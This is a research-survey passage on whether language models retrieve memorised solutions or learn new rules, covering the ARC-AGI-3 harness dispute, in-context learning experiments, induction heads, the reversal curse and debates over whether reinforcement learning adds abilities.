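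Large companies could do this on a much bigger scale. A model can write new puzzles, solve them, keep the solutions that a program confirms, and train on the reasoning that led to them. After millions of puzzles, most hidden rules would be similar to one it had practised. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not companies intended it. As evidence, it quotes a chain of thought by Gemini 3 Deep Think that refers to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the correct ARC-AGI colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test.

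This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC-AGI material in training, but weak evidence that practice explains the score, since the colour code appears in the public puzzles and in much of the software written for them. A model that recognises the format still has to solve the puzzles.

### The harness dispute

ARC-AGI-3 games are long, so a model has to remember what it has learned. The official harness originally discarded the model's private reasoning after each move. The harness also dropped the oldest part of the game's record when the record exceeded 175,000 characters. Each view of the grid has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the record would hold about 40 views.

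In July 2026, OpenAI published a test of GPT-5.6 Sol with two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning, and the other, which OpenAI calls compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. With both, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used about a sixth as many output tokens. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but Opus 5 had played hidden games, which are harder than the public ones.

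ARC Prize had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In earlier tests, a harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but left it at 0% on another game. People had designed that harness with a few public games in mind, so they had done some of the problem-solving themselves. In his response to OpenAI, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings that every customer can use.

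ARC Prize now reports two scores. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, so all companies' models are tested under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own features for managing context. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

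TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* rightly objects to comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the official harness, which lacks these features. But the headline overstates the harness's effect. Similar features raised Sol's score only to 38.3%, and on easier games, so most of the difference between Sol and Astra must come from the models.

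With preserved reasoning, the harness gives Astra back its own conclusions about the current game. These can't have come from the training text, so this isn't the kind of retrieval that critics have in mind either. A person who takes notes while learning a game does the same thing. "Heavy prompt optimization" isn't a good description of keeping and summarising what the model has already written, though Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that outside researchers attribute Astra's record scores to it.

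### Failed test or familiar territory?

Chollet designed these puzzles so that a system relying on retrieval would fail, and language models failed them for five years. They now solve hidden games. In ARC Prize's test with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of levels. The retrieval account seems to have failed a test chosen by one of its best-known defenders.

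Astra's notes support that reading. In one game, it tracked the lengths of several moving parts and planned the order in which to extend and shorten them, in a shorthand it made up. With a different harness that let it run code, it wrote a maze solver for a game with guards and moving patrols, then a program to check its predictions against what happened. Reciting a memorised list of moves would require none of this. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomed these explicit models of a game's rules, which he had long argued AI needed, but said nobody yet knows how robust the ability is.

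Alternatively, companies may have trained their models on similar puzzles. ARC Prize has published 25 games and the software that runs them, so a company could generate thousands of imitations for training. The hidden games are deliberately unlike the public ones, which makes such training less effective, but outsiders can't check what Astra trained on.

Scores from October and November 2026 give this reading some support, at least for ARC-AGI-2. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2 and 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3, and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and 2.6%. If high scores on the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles reflected a general ability to work out new rules, these models would probably do better on the ARC-AGI-3 games. However, the games also require exploration and a long memory, so familiarity may not fully explain the gap.

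Practice on similar puzzles matters a great deal for Chollet's definition of intelligence. A model that needs a million practice games to match the score of a person who has played a few dozen is much less efficient at acquiring skills. Practice matters less for whether the model retrieves its answers. It may teach a general way of exploring games, but the player must still discover the rules of a hidden game. The model would then be using a learned procedure rather than retrieving an answer, even if the procedure took a lot of practice to learn.

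Comparisons of efficiency also depend on which resource is measured. Astra used fewer moves than people, but its run with the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or roughly $475 each. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on earlier versions differed in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000.

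*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a separate objection, that ARC-AGI may measure skill at one kind of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) had already questioned what o3's score showed about intelligence. These are reasons to be cautious about claims of general intelligence, but a narrow test can still show that a model solved problems whose answers it hadn't stored.

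### What Chollet and ARC Prize now think

The ARC Prize Foundation now applies the retrieval account only to language models without long reasoning, which it says are limited to memorisation and "interpolative retrieval". It credits reasoning models with some fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. In its *ARC-AGI-3* paper, it argued that these models reason well only in fields that their training covers and where a program can check the answers, while human reasoning is not bound by domain knowledge. This overstates the difference, since people also reason better about familiar subjects, as in Wason's card task.

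Astra then did better than ARC Prize had expected. Before launching ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize thought models might solve the games but would need many more moves than people. It now reports that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reports that Chollet found progress to be twice as fast as he had predicted and now expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) sooner than he did before.

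OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that people might look back on Astra as the first AGI. ARC Prize calls the model "meaningful progress towards generalization" but says "we are not claiming that it is AGI". When it released ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. It is now considering how to test open-ended innovation, where a system would have to find a worthwhile problem as well as solve it.

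## Learning a task from examples in the prompt

In an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the solver has to find the rule from a few worked examples. Language models have done simpler tasks of this kind since GPT-3. If the prompt is "maison → house, chat → cat, chien →", a model continues with "dog" without being instructed to translate.

Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning is really learning. The examples may only show the model which task from pretraining to perform, or the model may learn a new task from them. Picking out a known task is a kind of retrieval, though the model retrieves a skill rather than a text. This is the obvious explanation for "chien", since LLMs are trained on a lot of French. Tasks that the training text doesn't contain are harder to explain this way.

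### Choosing among known tasks

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known retrieval account of in-context learning. In its example, a prompt states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, then ends with "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most probable next word is "Polish", although "a physicist" would also be true.

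Xie and colleagues suppose that every training document follows a hidden concept, such as the usual pattern of a short biography. To predict later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from earlier ones. It can do the same with the examples in a prompt:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

The prediction is an average of what each concept would predict, weighted by how probable the concept is given the prompt. Suppose there are only two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then occupation", and they start out equally likely. If each example is 20 times as probable under the nationality concept, the odds after two examples are 400 to 1 in favor of that concept, and "Polish" is by far the most likely completion.

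Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, such a model's predictions become as good as possible. This holds even though prompts differ from ordinary text, where a biography rarely jumps from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi". The proof requires each example to reveal more about the concept than the unusual format obscures. It also assumes that the prompt's concept appears in the pretraining data, so it explains how a model could identify a known task but doesn't cover unknown ones.

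LLMs may not follow Bayes' rule exactly. If a Bayesian learner gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads, its possible estimates after the next toss, weighted by the probability of each result, must also average 60%. Otherwise, it should already have a different estimate. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that LLMs violate this requirement, called the martingale property.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether models use the answers in the examples at all. A typical task was to label a text as positive or negative after seeing 16 labelled examples. They replaced the correct labels in the examples with random ones. This usually lowered scores by no more than 5 percentage points across six language models, including GPT-3, and up to 26 datasets.

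Other changes to the examples lowered scores more. Replacing the example texts with random sentences from elsewhere lowered them by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the text. The examples therefore seem to have helped by indicating the kind of text, the possible answers and their format. Min and colleagues concluded that, on a strict definition of learning, the models hadn't learned new tasks.

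Random labels are a mild test, though, because with two to choose from, about half will be right. Min and colleagues also tried labels that were always wrong. On multiple-choice questions, the model GPT-J kept 97% of the benefit of having examples, but on classification its score fell by nearly 10 points. Even random labels lowered its score by nearly 14 points on one set of financial texts. So the pairing of text and label matters in some cases, although the average drop from random labels is small. The tasks were also familiar, so a model could ignore useless labels and rely on what it had learned about positive and negative writing.

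### Labels that contradict the training text

A clearer test is to swap the labels in the examples, so that positive reviews are called "negative" and negative reviews "positive". A model that uses the examples only to recognise the task will still label new reviews correctly, while one that learns the swapped labels will give the opposite answers and score below 50% against the original labels.

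Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, found that whether a model follows swapped labels in the prompt's examples depends on its size. Small models mostly ignored the swap. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, so it followed the swapped labels 77.5% of the time. The original GPT-3's accuracy fell only to about chance.

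The researchers also replaced the labels with "foo" and "bar", words unrelated to the texts. Small models then did much worse, but large ones did only slightly worse. The largest could even sort lists of numbers into "foo" and "bar" by a linear rule, where knowing language wouldn't help. These results are hard to explain if examples only point the model to a task it already knows.

Google's PaLM models fell to as low as 31% accuracy with swapped labels, but versions further trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. That training also made models better at learning "foo" and "bar" as labels. It seems to have strengthened both the ability to learn new labels and the tendency to use the ordinary meanings of familiar ones.

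Swapped labels are still harder to follow than normal ones. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that LLaMa and Falcon models usually did significantly worse with them. The swapped task is also only slightly new, because the model can already tell good reviews from bad and just has to exchange two words. *Beyond the Black Box* (2024) argues that adapting to the swap is consistent with Bayesian learning, since a model that already knows the task "classify, but with the labels exchanged" can select it. Like "retrieval" in general, this explanation can't be tested unless someone can say in advance which tasks the model knows.

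### A rule for two numbers

When tasks use numbers, researchers can control exactly which ones are in the store. Suppose a prompt shows that (1, 0) gives 2 and (0, 1) gives 3, then asks what (2, 1) gives. If the rule has the form w₁a + w₂b, the examples imply that w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, so the answer is 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7. Least squares, the standard way to fit such a rule, chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error, which here are also 2 and 3.

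A stored-task retriever has only the rules it met in training. It compares each one with the examples and gives it a weight proportional to exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the rule's total squared error and σ² is the amount of noise it expects. Suppose it has stored three rules and σ² is 0.25:

| Stored rule | Predictions for the two examples | E | Share of the weight | Answer for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
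| 2a + 2b | 2 and 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 6 |
| 3a + 4b | 3 and 4 | 2 | 0.12 | 10 |
| 5b | 0 and 5 | 8 | Almost 0 | 5 |

The retriever answers 0.88 × 6 + 0.12 × 10, or about 6.5. No stored rule gives this answer, so a retriever can produce something new by blending rules. But more examples will only increase the weight it gives to 2a + 2b, the nearest rule it has, so its answer will settle at 6 instead of 7. The least-squares learner also benefits from training, since it assumes that the rule is linear, but it doesn't need to have seen this particular rule in training.

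Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, ran this kind of test with 20 numbers in each input instead of two. They trained a small transformer from scratch only on prompts of this type, not on text, with a new random rule for every prompt. After 40 examples of an unseen rule, its error was below 0.001 on a scale where always answering zero would score about 1. It did nearly as well as least squares no matter how many examples it was given.

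The model was trained on 32 million rules. Garg and colleagues calculated that the best of these for a given prompt would have an error of about 0.2, at least 200 times the model's. They then trained another model on only 10,000 rules. The best stored rule would have an error of about 0.5, yet this model did about as well as the first. It can't have been looking up a rule from training, so it must have learned a procedure for finding the rule from the prompt.

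The same approach worked for decision trees and small neural networks. But each model was trained on only one type of function, and each new rule was a new instance of that type. The experiments prove that next-token training can produce a general learning procedure, but not that an LLM has one that works for every task a user might set.

### How a transformer can learn from its prompt

The simplest known mechanism is a circuit for copying. At each position in the text, a part of the transformer called an attention head scores the earlier positions and copies information from those that score highest. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that continue a repeated pattern by predicting B after A B … A.

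The circuit uses two heads in different layers. Suppose a text begins "The cat sat on the mat" and later reaches "The cat" again. The head in the earlier layer has already added a record of the preceding word to each word's position, so the position of "sat" is marked as following "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head in the later layer uses that record to locate "sat" and copies it, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next word.

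This works equally well for invented words, because the circuit matches whatever tokens are in the prompt. The circuit is a very simple procedure that the model learns during training rather than part of its design. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed that in a simplified transformer, the training time before the circuit appears grows with the square of the prompt's length.

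Researchers can test how much models depend on these heads by switching them off. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that doing so reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights to chance at predicting artificial sequences. A model with 3 billion weights got much worse but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

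Copying can't explain the answer 7, which appears nowhere in the prompt. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes that attention can imitate gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error by which developers train networks. For a linear rule with weights w, inputs xᵢ, outputs yᵢ and step size η, one step is

w ← w + η × Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ) xᵢ

Starting from w = (0, 0) with η = 1, the examples above give 2 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0, 1) = (2, 3), which is the right rule. The resulting prediction for the query (2, 1) is

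2 × [(1, 0)·(2, 1)] + 3 × [(0, 1)·(2, 1)] = 2 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 7

An attention head can compute this sum directly. It scores each example by how well the example's input matches the query, which gives 2 and 1, and adds up the examples' outputs in proportion to those scores. The model's own weights stay fixed, and w exists only as a step in the calculation.

One step was enough here because the inputs were so simple. If the examples were (1, 0) → 2 and (1, 1) → 5, the same rule would fit, but a single step would give the weights (7, 5) and the answer 19. The model would have to take several smaller steps, and the proposal is that each layer performs one. The 2022 paper reports that transformers trained on simple regression do learn to work this way.

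Critics accept that transformers can fit linear rules but dispute how they do it. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that they use a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error as well as its slope and so needs fewer steps than a method that uses slope alone. The neatest constructions also use a simplified form of attention and concern networks trained on regression, so an LLM that learns to label reviews "foo" and "bar" may work quite differently.

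Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a more general claim, that examples in a prompt have the same effect as a small change to the model's weights. Let a be the vector that attention passes on without the examples, d the change that the examples make to it, and W the weights that multiply it next. Then

W(a + d) = (W + W d aᵀ / ‖a‖²) a

The right-hand side applies altered weights to the original vector. This helps explain how a model with fixed weights can behave as if it had been trained. But the equation is true for any d, whether the examples are helpful or nonsense, so it doesn't explain why the change is usually an improvement.

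### From stored tasks to new ones

The evidence so far seems to conflict. Min and colleagues' models behaved as if they were retrieving known tasks, and Garg and colleagues' as if they were learning new ones. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) showed that the same kind of model can do either, depending on how many different tasks it was trained on.

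They used linear rules with eight numbers in each input and some noise in the outputs. For each model they fixed a set of rules, from very few to over a million, and generated fresh examples of those rules throughout training. They then compared its predictions with those of two ideal methods. One was the stored-task retriever, which is the best possible method if the rule is certain to come from the training set. The other was ridge regression, which is best if the rule could be any at all. Ridge regression is least squares with a correction for noise:

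w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Each row of X is an example's input, and y lists the outputs. In the two-number problem, with σ² = 0.25, ridge regression divides both weights by 1.25 and gives 5.6. It shrinks the weights this much because there are only two noisy examples. If the prompt repeated both examples ten times, ridge regression would give 6.8 and the retriever would give 6.0.

Models trained on up to about 64 rules behaved like the retriever, doing well on those rules but badly on new ones. With more rules, they moved towards ridge regression. Longer training on the same rules made models more like the retriever if the number of rules was below a threshold somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768. Above that threshold, it made them more like ridge regression, and so better at rules they had never seen.

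This is surprising because the retriever would have had a lower training loss. Not reaching the lowest loss helped the model here, although it made the model fail in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path puzzle.

The model probably didn't succeed just by storing so many rules that one was always close enough. The number of rules needed to cover all the possibilities grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but the threshold only doubled each time the researchers doubled the inputs, from 8 to 16 to 32. With about a million rules, the models stayed close to ridge regression at all three input counts, while the ideal retriever fell further behind as the inputs increased. Smaller models switched to ridge regression at a lower threshold, possibly because they had less room to store rules.

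If language works the same way, an LLM could retrieve tasks in areas where its training text was narrow and learn them where the text was varied. That would fit newer models' better results on disguised planning puzzles, if those models trained on more varied text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to divide a large text corpus into tasks or count them, so nobody can say which side of such a threshold an LLM is on for a given kind of problem.

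### New rules and new kinds of rule

All the unseen rules in that experiment were linear, like the ones in training. *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) tested rules of a different kind from those in training. The researchers trained a small transformer on functions that were either straight lines or sine waves. Given a few points from one of these functions, the model identified which type it was and predicted further points well. Given points from a weighted sum of a line and a wave, it made reasonable predictions if one of the two dominated, but erratic ones if both contributed substantially.

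The model couldn't add two familiar functions, which is about as simple as a new combination gets. This supports Chollet's view that a model can't assemble its stored programs into a new one. However, the model was very different from an LLM. It had 9.5 million weights, had never seen functions added together, and had to answer in a single pass with no chain of thought. An LLM has read many explanations of how to add functions. The result does show that a model can be good at learning each of two kinds of task without being good at learning their combinations.

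de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, ran a very large test on actual LLMs, with 1.89 million predictions from each of four models, including GPT-4o. The nine tasks used artificial symbols so that knowledge of language would be little help. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of 0s and 1s contained an even number of zeros, and in another whether a list of moves led out of a maze.

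The models did learn from the examples. Accuracy was highest with 50 to 100 of them, far more than most earlier studies used, and at that point replacing the instructions with random words made little difference. But accuracy fell as the test questions became less like the examples, especially when the prompt asked for a chain of thought. Average accuracy on closely related tasks differed by up to 31 percentage points. On half the tasks, traditional methods such as decision trees beat the average LLM result. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but that it isn't robust.

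The study left out reasoning models, which can check a maze move by move before they answer, so its results apply to an older way of using LLMs. *Illusion or Algorithm?* by Niu and colleagues (2025) similarly concluded that in-context learning goes beyond memorisation but falls short of an independent symbolic algorithm.

### A language from one book

Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers, and LLMs' training data contains very little of it. In 2023, Garrett Tanzer and colleagues gave several models material from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, along with a word list and some translated sentences, and asked them to translate to and from English. The models' translations were partly correct, but worse than those of a person who had studied the same material. Google later reported that Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the whole grammar in its prompt, did about as well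 as that person.

A grammar book contains many translated sentences as well as explanations, so a model given one could learn to translate from either. The book explains, for example, that the ending "-et" makes a word for a person, so "leng" (village) becomes "lenget" (villager), and then prints a sentence about gathering the village people in both languages. *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language* (2024) tested the explanations and the translated sentences separately and found that nearly all the improvement came from the translated sentences.

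The models seem to have learned Kalamang much as they handle "maison → house", by matching words and phrases with their translations, and to have made little use of the stated rules. They still learned most of what they needed from the prompt, since they could hardly have recalled the vocabulary from training. This suggests that models of that time were better at following examples than at applying an unfamiliar rule from a description.

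*CL-bench* (2026), by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, tests the same weakness with a wide range of tasks whose prompts contain new material that the model must learn and use. When it came out in February, ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. GPT-6 Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that these low scores reflect the models of early 2026 more than any fixed limit.

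Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, also used theory to study tasks outside the training data. They derived an upper limit on the error of in-context learning, and this limit rises as a prompt becomes less like the pretraining data. The actual error may be below the limit, so the result doesn't prove that a model must fail on unfamiliar tasks. They also found that a chain of thought helps if it divides a task into parts that are easier to learn and the prompt has good examples of each part.

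*Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) applies this idea to the Bayesian account. If a task had zero probability in pretraining, no number of examples can select it, because zero multiplied by any amount of evidence is still zero. But a model could carry out the task as a series of tasks it does know, using the result of each step as the input to the next. With a chain of thought, a model that knew lines and waves could in principle fit their sum by fitting a line, subtracting it from the points, fitting a wave to what was left, and repeating until both fitted. Yadlowsky and colleagues' transformer could not do this because it had to produce each prediction in one pass.

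## Training experiments on combining facts and skills

When a commercial LLM combines two ideas correctly, outsiders usually can't rule out that its training text already contained the combination. Researchers can remove this doubt by choosing the training text themselves. They teach a model invented facts or skills, leave out a combination of them, and test whether the model can produce it.

Few research groups can afford to train a large model from scratch. The rest either train a small one, which may lack abilities that larger models have, or train an existing model further (fine-tuning). Researchers who fine-tune a model know exactly what they added, but not everything in its earlier training data.

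### Facts learned in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Reversal Curse* that LLMs often can't reverse a fact in this way. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about imaginary people, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each worded 30 ways.

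When a new question gave the description and asked for the name, the same order as in training, the largest GPT-3 model was right 96.7% of the time. When the question gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. For facts that put the name first in training, accuracy was 50.0% in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. On these reversed questions, the model gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one from the same set, so it had not even partly learned the facts in that direction. Larger models, more data, and training on other facts in both orders didn't help. Yet an LLM can easily reverse a fact that appears in its prompt.

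The effect is milder with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent's name, it could name the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This is weaker evidence, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

A simple explanation is that next-token training on the sentence about Hawthorne trains the model to predict his name from the title of his work, but never the title from his name, because the name comes later. Similarly, a phone book contains everyone's number, but it is sorted by name, so it is little use for finding out whose number you have.

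Changing how models are trained removes much of the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model that learns by filling gaps in text, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on ordinary text and on the same text with its word order reversed, keeping names intact. These models did far better on reversed questions. The curse therefore results from predicting text in one direction and is not a general limit of neural networks.

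### A city that no document named

*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that models can infer a fact that no training document states, although the reversal curse suggests that they don't infer even the simplest consequences of their training documents.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on short documents about places with names like "City 50337". Each document gave only the distance or compass direction between one of these places and a known city, such as 16,900 km to Sydney. That distance puts City 50337 on a circle around Sydney. The distance to a second known city gives another circle, which usually crosses the first at two points, and the distance to a third shows which point is right. To make this harder, they used only known cities at least 2,000 km away and added some error to the distances.

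They then asked the model which city City 50337 was, which country it was in and what people ate there. With no distances in the prompt and no chain of thought, the model scored well above the baseline and often correctly identified the city as Paris. No single document was enough to identify the city, so the model had to combine evidence from many.

Models also learned whether a coin was biased from separate reports of single flips. After training on pairs of inputs and outputs from a hidden function, such as 19 and 6, they could sometimes state the rule (here, divide by 3 and round down) and work out an input from an output. The ability was unreliable, and the models never learned some functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave both models.

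Training may lead a model to infer only what helps it predict the training text. This would explain why GPT-3.5 could infer that City 50337 was Paris from scattered distances, while GPT-3 couldn't reverse a single sentence. GPT-3.5 had already learned roughly how far Paris is from other cities, so linking City 50337 to Paris improved its predictions for thousands of documents at once. Recalling the title *Abyssal Melodies* from Hawthorne's name would not have improved GPT-3's predictions for any document that gave the title first.

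The questions also differ in the cues they provide. "What is City 50337?" contains the name used in the training documents, while a reversed question gives the original answer and asks for the name. Finding a function's input from its output looks like a reversal too, but the question still names the function, and the model can already undo common operations. If this explanation is right, a model that can identify City 50337 as Paris may still fail when asked which numbered city Paris is.

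The Paris result counts against the idea that a model can only return text it has stored. But the model had already been trained on text about Paris, so the task was closer to identifying a known place from clues than to forming a new concept.

### The chain-of-thought "mirage"

The city experiment did not allow a chain of thought. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether models that write out their steps can combine operations in a new way.

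They trained small models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters. One is the shift cipher with a shift of 13, which turns APPLE into NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, which turns APPLE into PPLEA. They trained the models to do two operations in a row and write down the intermediate result.

The models got everything right on the pairs of operations they had been trained on. In another test, the training included the cipher twice, the cipher followed by the move, and the move followed by the cipher, but never the move twice. When asked to do the move twice, the models wrote the correct intermediate result every time but the correct final answer only 0.01% of the time. They tended to follow the most similar pair from training. With APPLE, this would mean correctly writing PPLEA, then applying the cipher to get CCYRN instead of moving another letter to get PLEAP.

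When models that had practised the two operations in only one order were asked for the other order, they wrote the wrong intermediate result but always got the right final answer, because the order doesn't affect it. Their written steps followed a memorised routine instead of the instructions. Models also failed on strings only one letter longer or shorter than those in training.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that limits how much worse a model can do on test data than on training data:

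test error ≤ training error + 2B × D + a term that shrinks with more data

Here B is the largest possible error on one example, and D measures how different the training and test data are, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If a test uses only combinations absent from the training data, D is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. The theorem therefore doesn't predict failure, and the same useless limit would apply to a model that could add any two unseen numbers perfectly.

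The experiments are better evidence, but the training data did little to make the models learn the operations separately. There were only four possible pairs of operations, and the models trained on at most three of them in this test. The only example of a repeated operation was applying the cipher twice, which gives back the original word. A small model may memorise the tasks when it trains on a few but learn a general method when it trains on many, as Raventós and colleagues found with linear rules. An LLM's training text contains far more combinations of far more operations.

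The models quickly learned the missing combination when examples of it made up about 0.015% of the fine-tuning data. Zhao and colleagues take this as evidence that models depend on having seen similar patterns, but it could equally mean that the models already had most of what they needed to learn the combination.

Most of these models had between 62,000 and 3 billion weights. Models with 8 and 14 billion weights showed similar trends when fine-tuned on the same kind of data, so size alone may not solve the problem. But fine-tuning on a few fixed routines can teach even a capable model to follow those routines too closely. The experiments also trained models by imitation, whereas the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026 have had extensive reinforcement learning.

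### Does RL add ability or reliability?

RL on problems with checkable answers is often called RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Because the model learns from its own attempts, RL might only make it more reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) calls the debate over this unresolved.

Most of the debate depends on pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, then

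pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a test on any given attempt. After RL, the model always solves 70% of the problems and never solves the rest.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 70% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 24 | 71% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

After RL, the model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer. But the base model can solve more of the problems, given enough attempts and a way to pick out the right answers.

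Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They tested open models with up to 32 billion weights on mathematics, programming and questions about images, before and after RL. The RL versions did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, the original 32-billion-weight model was ahead by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

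Lucky guesses could explain some of this. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guesser would have a 64% chance of getting a given question right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for some of the hardest questions. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school arithmetic questions it got right, and for five of six AIME questions. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is much harder because answers have to pass a set of tests.

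By contrast, a model trained on a stronger model's chains of thought solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. So further training can extend what a model can do, but in these experiments the new methods came from the stronger model rather than from RL.

#### Why pass@k can hide new abilities

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, argue that a model's pass@256 can fall even when it has learned something new. RL typically makes about eight attempts at each training problem. If one succeeds, the model's estimated chance of success per attempt is 1 in 8, which already implies a pass@256 of almost 100%. Further training on that problem can barely raise the score, but it can make the model's attempts more alike, so that it loses rare solutions to other problems.

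In the researchers' own run, most of the later training was wasted in this way. Between the 5th and 20th pass through the training problems, single-attempt accuracy on two difficult tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When the researchers trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) similarly recommends that developers treat finding new solutions, making known ones reliable and protecting rare ones as separate aims.

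The claim that the base model "could already" solve something also has a problem. A language model gives every possible text some probability, however small, so with enough attempts it would eventually write any proof. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on the fact that 128 or 1,024 attempts are feasible in practice. The boundary between new ability and better reliability therefore depends on how many attempts someone is willing to run.

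Making each step more reliable can also let a model solve longer problems. Suppose a solution has 30 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time. It will finish correctly about once in 44,000 attempts, so even 1,024 attempts will nearly always yield no correct solution. If RL on shorter problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model will solve the long problem about 21% of the time. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) calls this obstacle the "Multiplicative Barrier" and argues that RL overcomes it by improving abilities the model already has. The finished solution may be new even though none of its steps are.

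### Learning to combine skills through RL

The best-known evidence that RL can do more comes from Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They first taught a model string functions one at a time, giving each a meaningless name such as func_16. They then hid the definitions and trained the model with RL on problems that applied one function to the result of another. For example, if one function reversed a string and another doubled it, "cat" would become "tac" and then "tactac".

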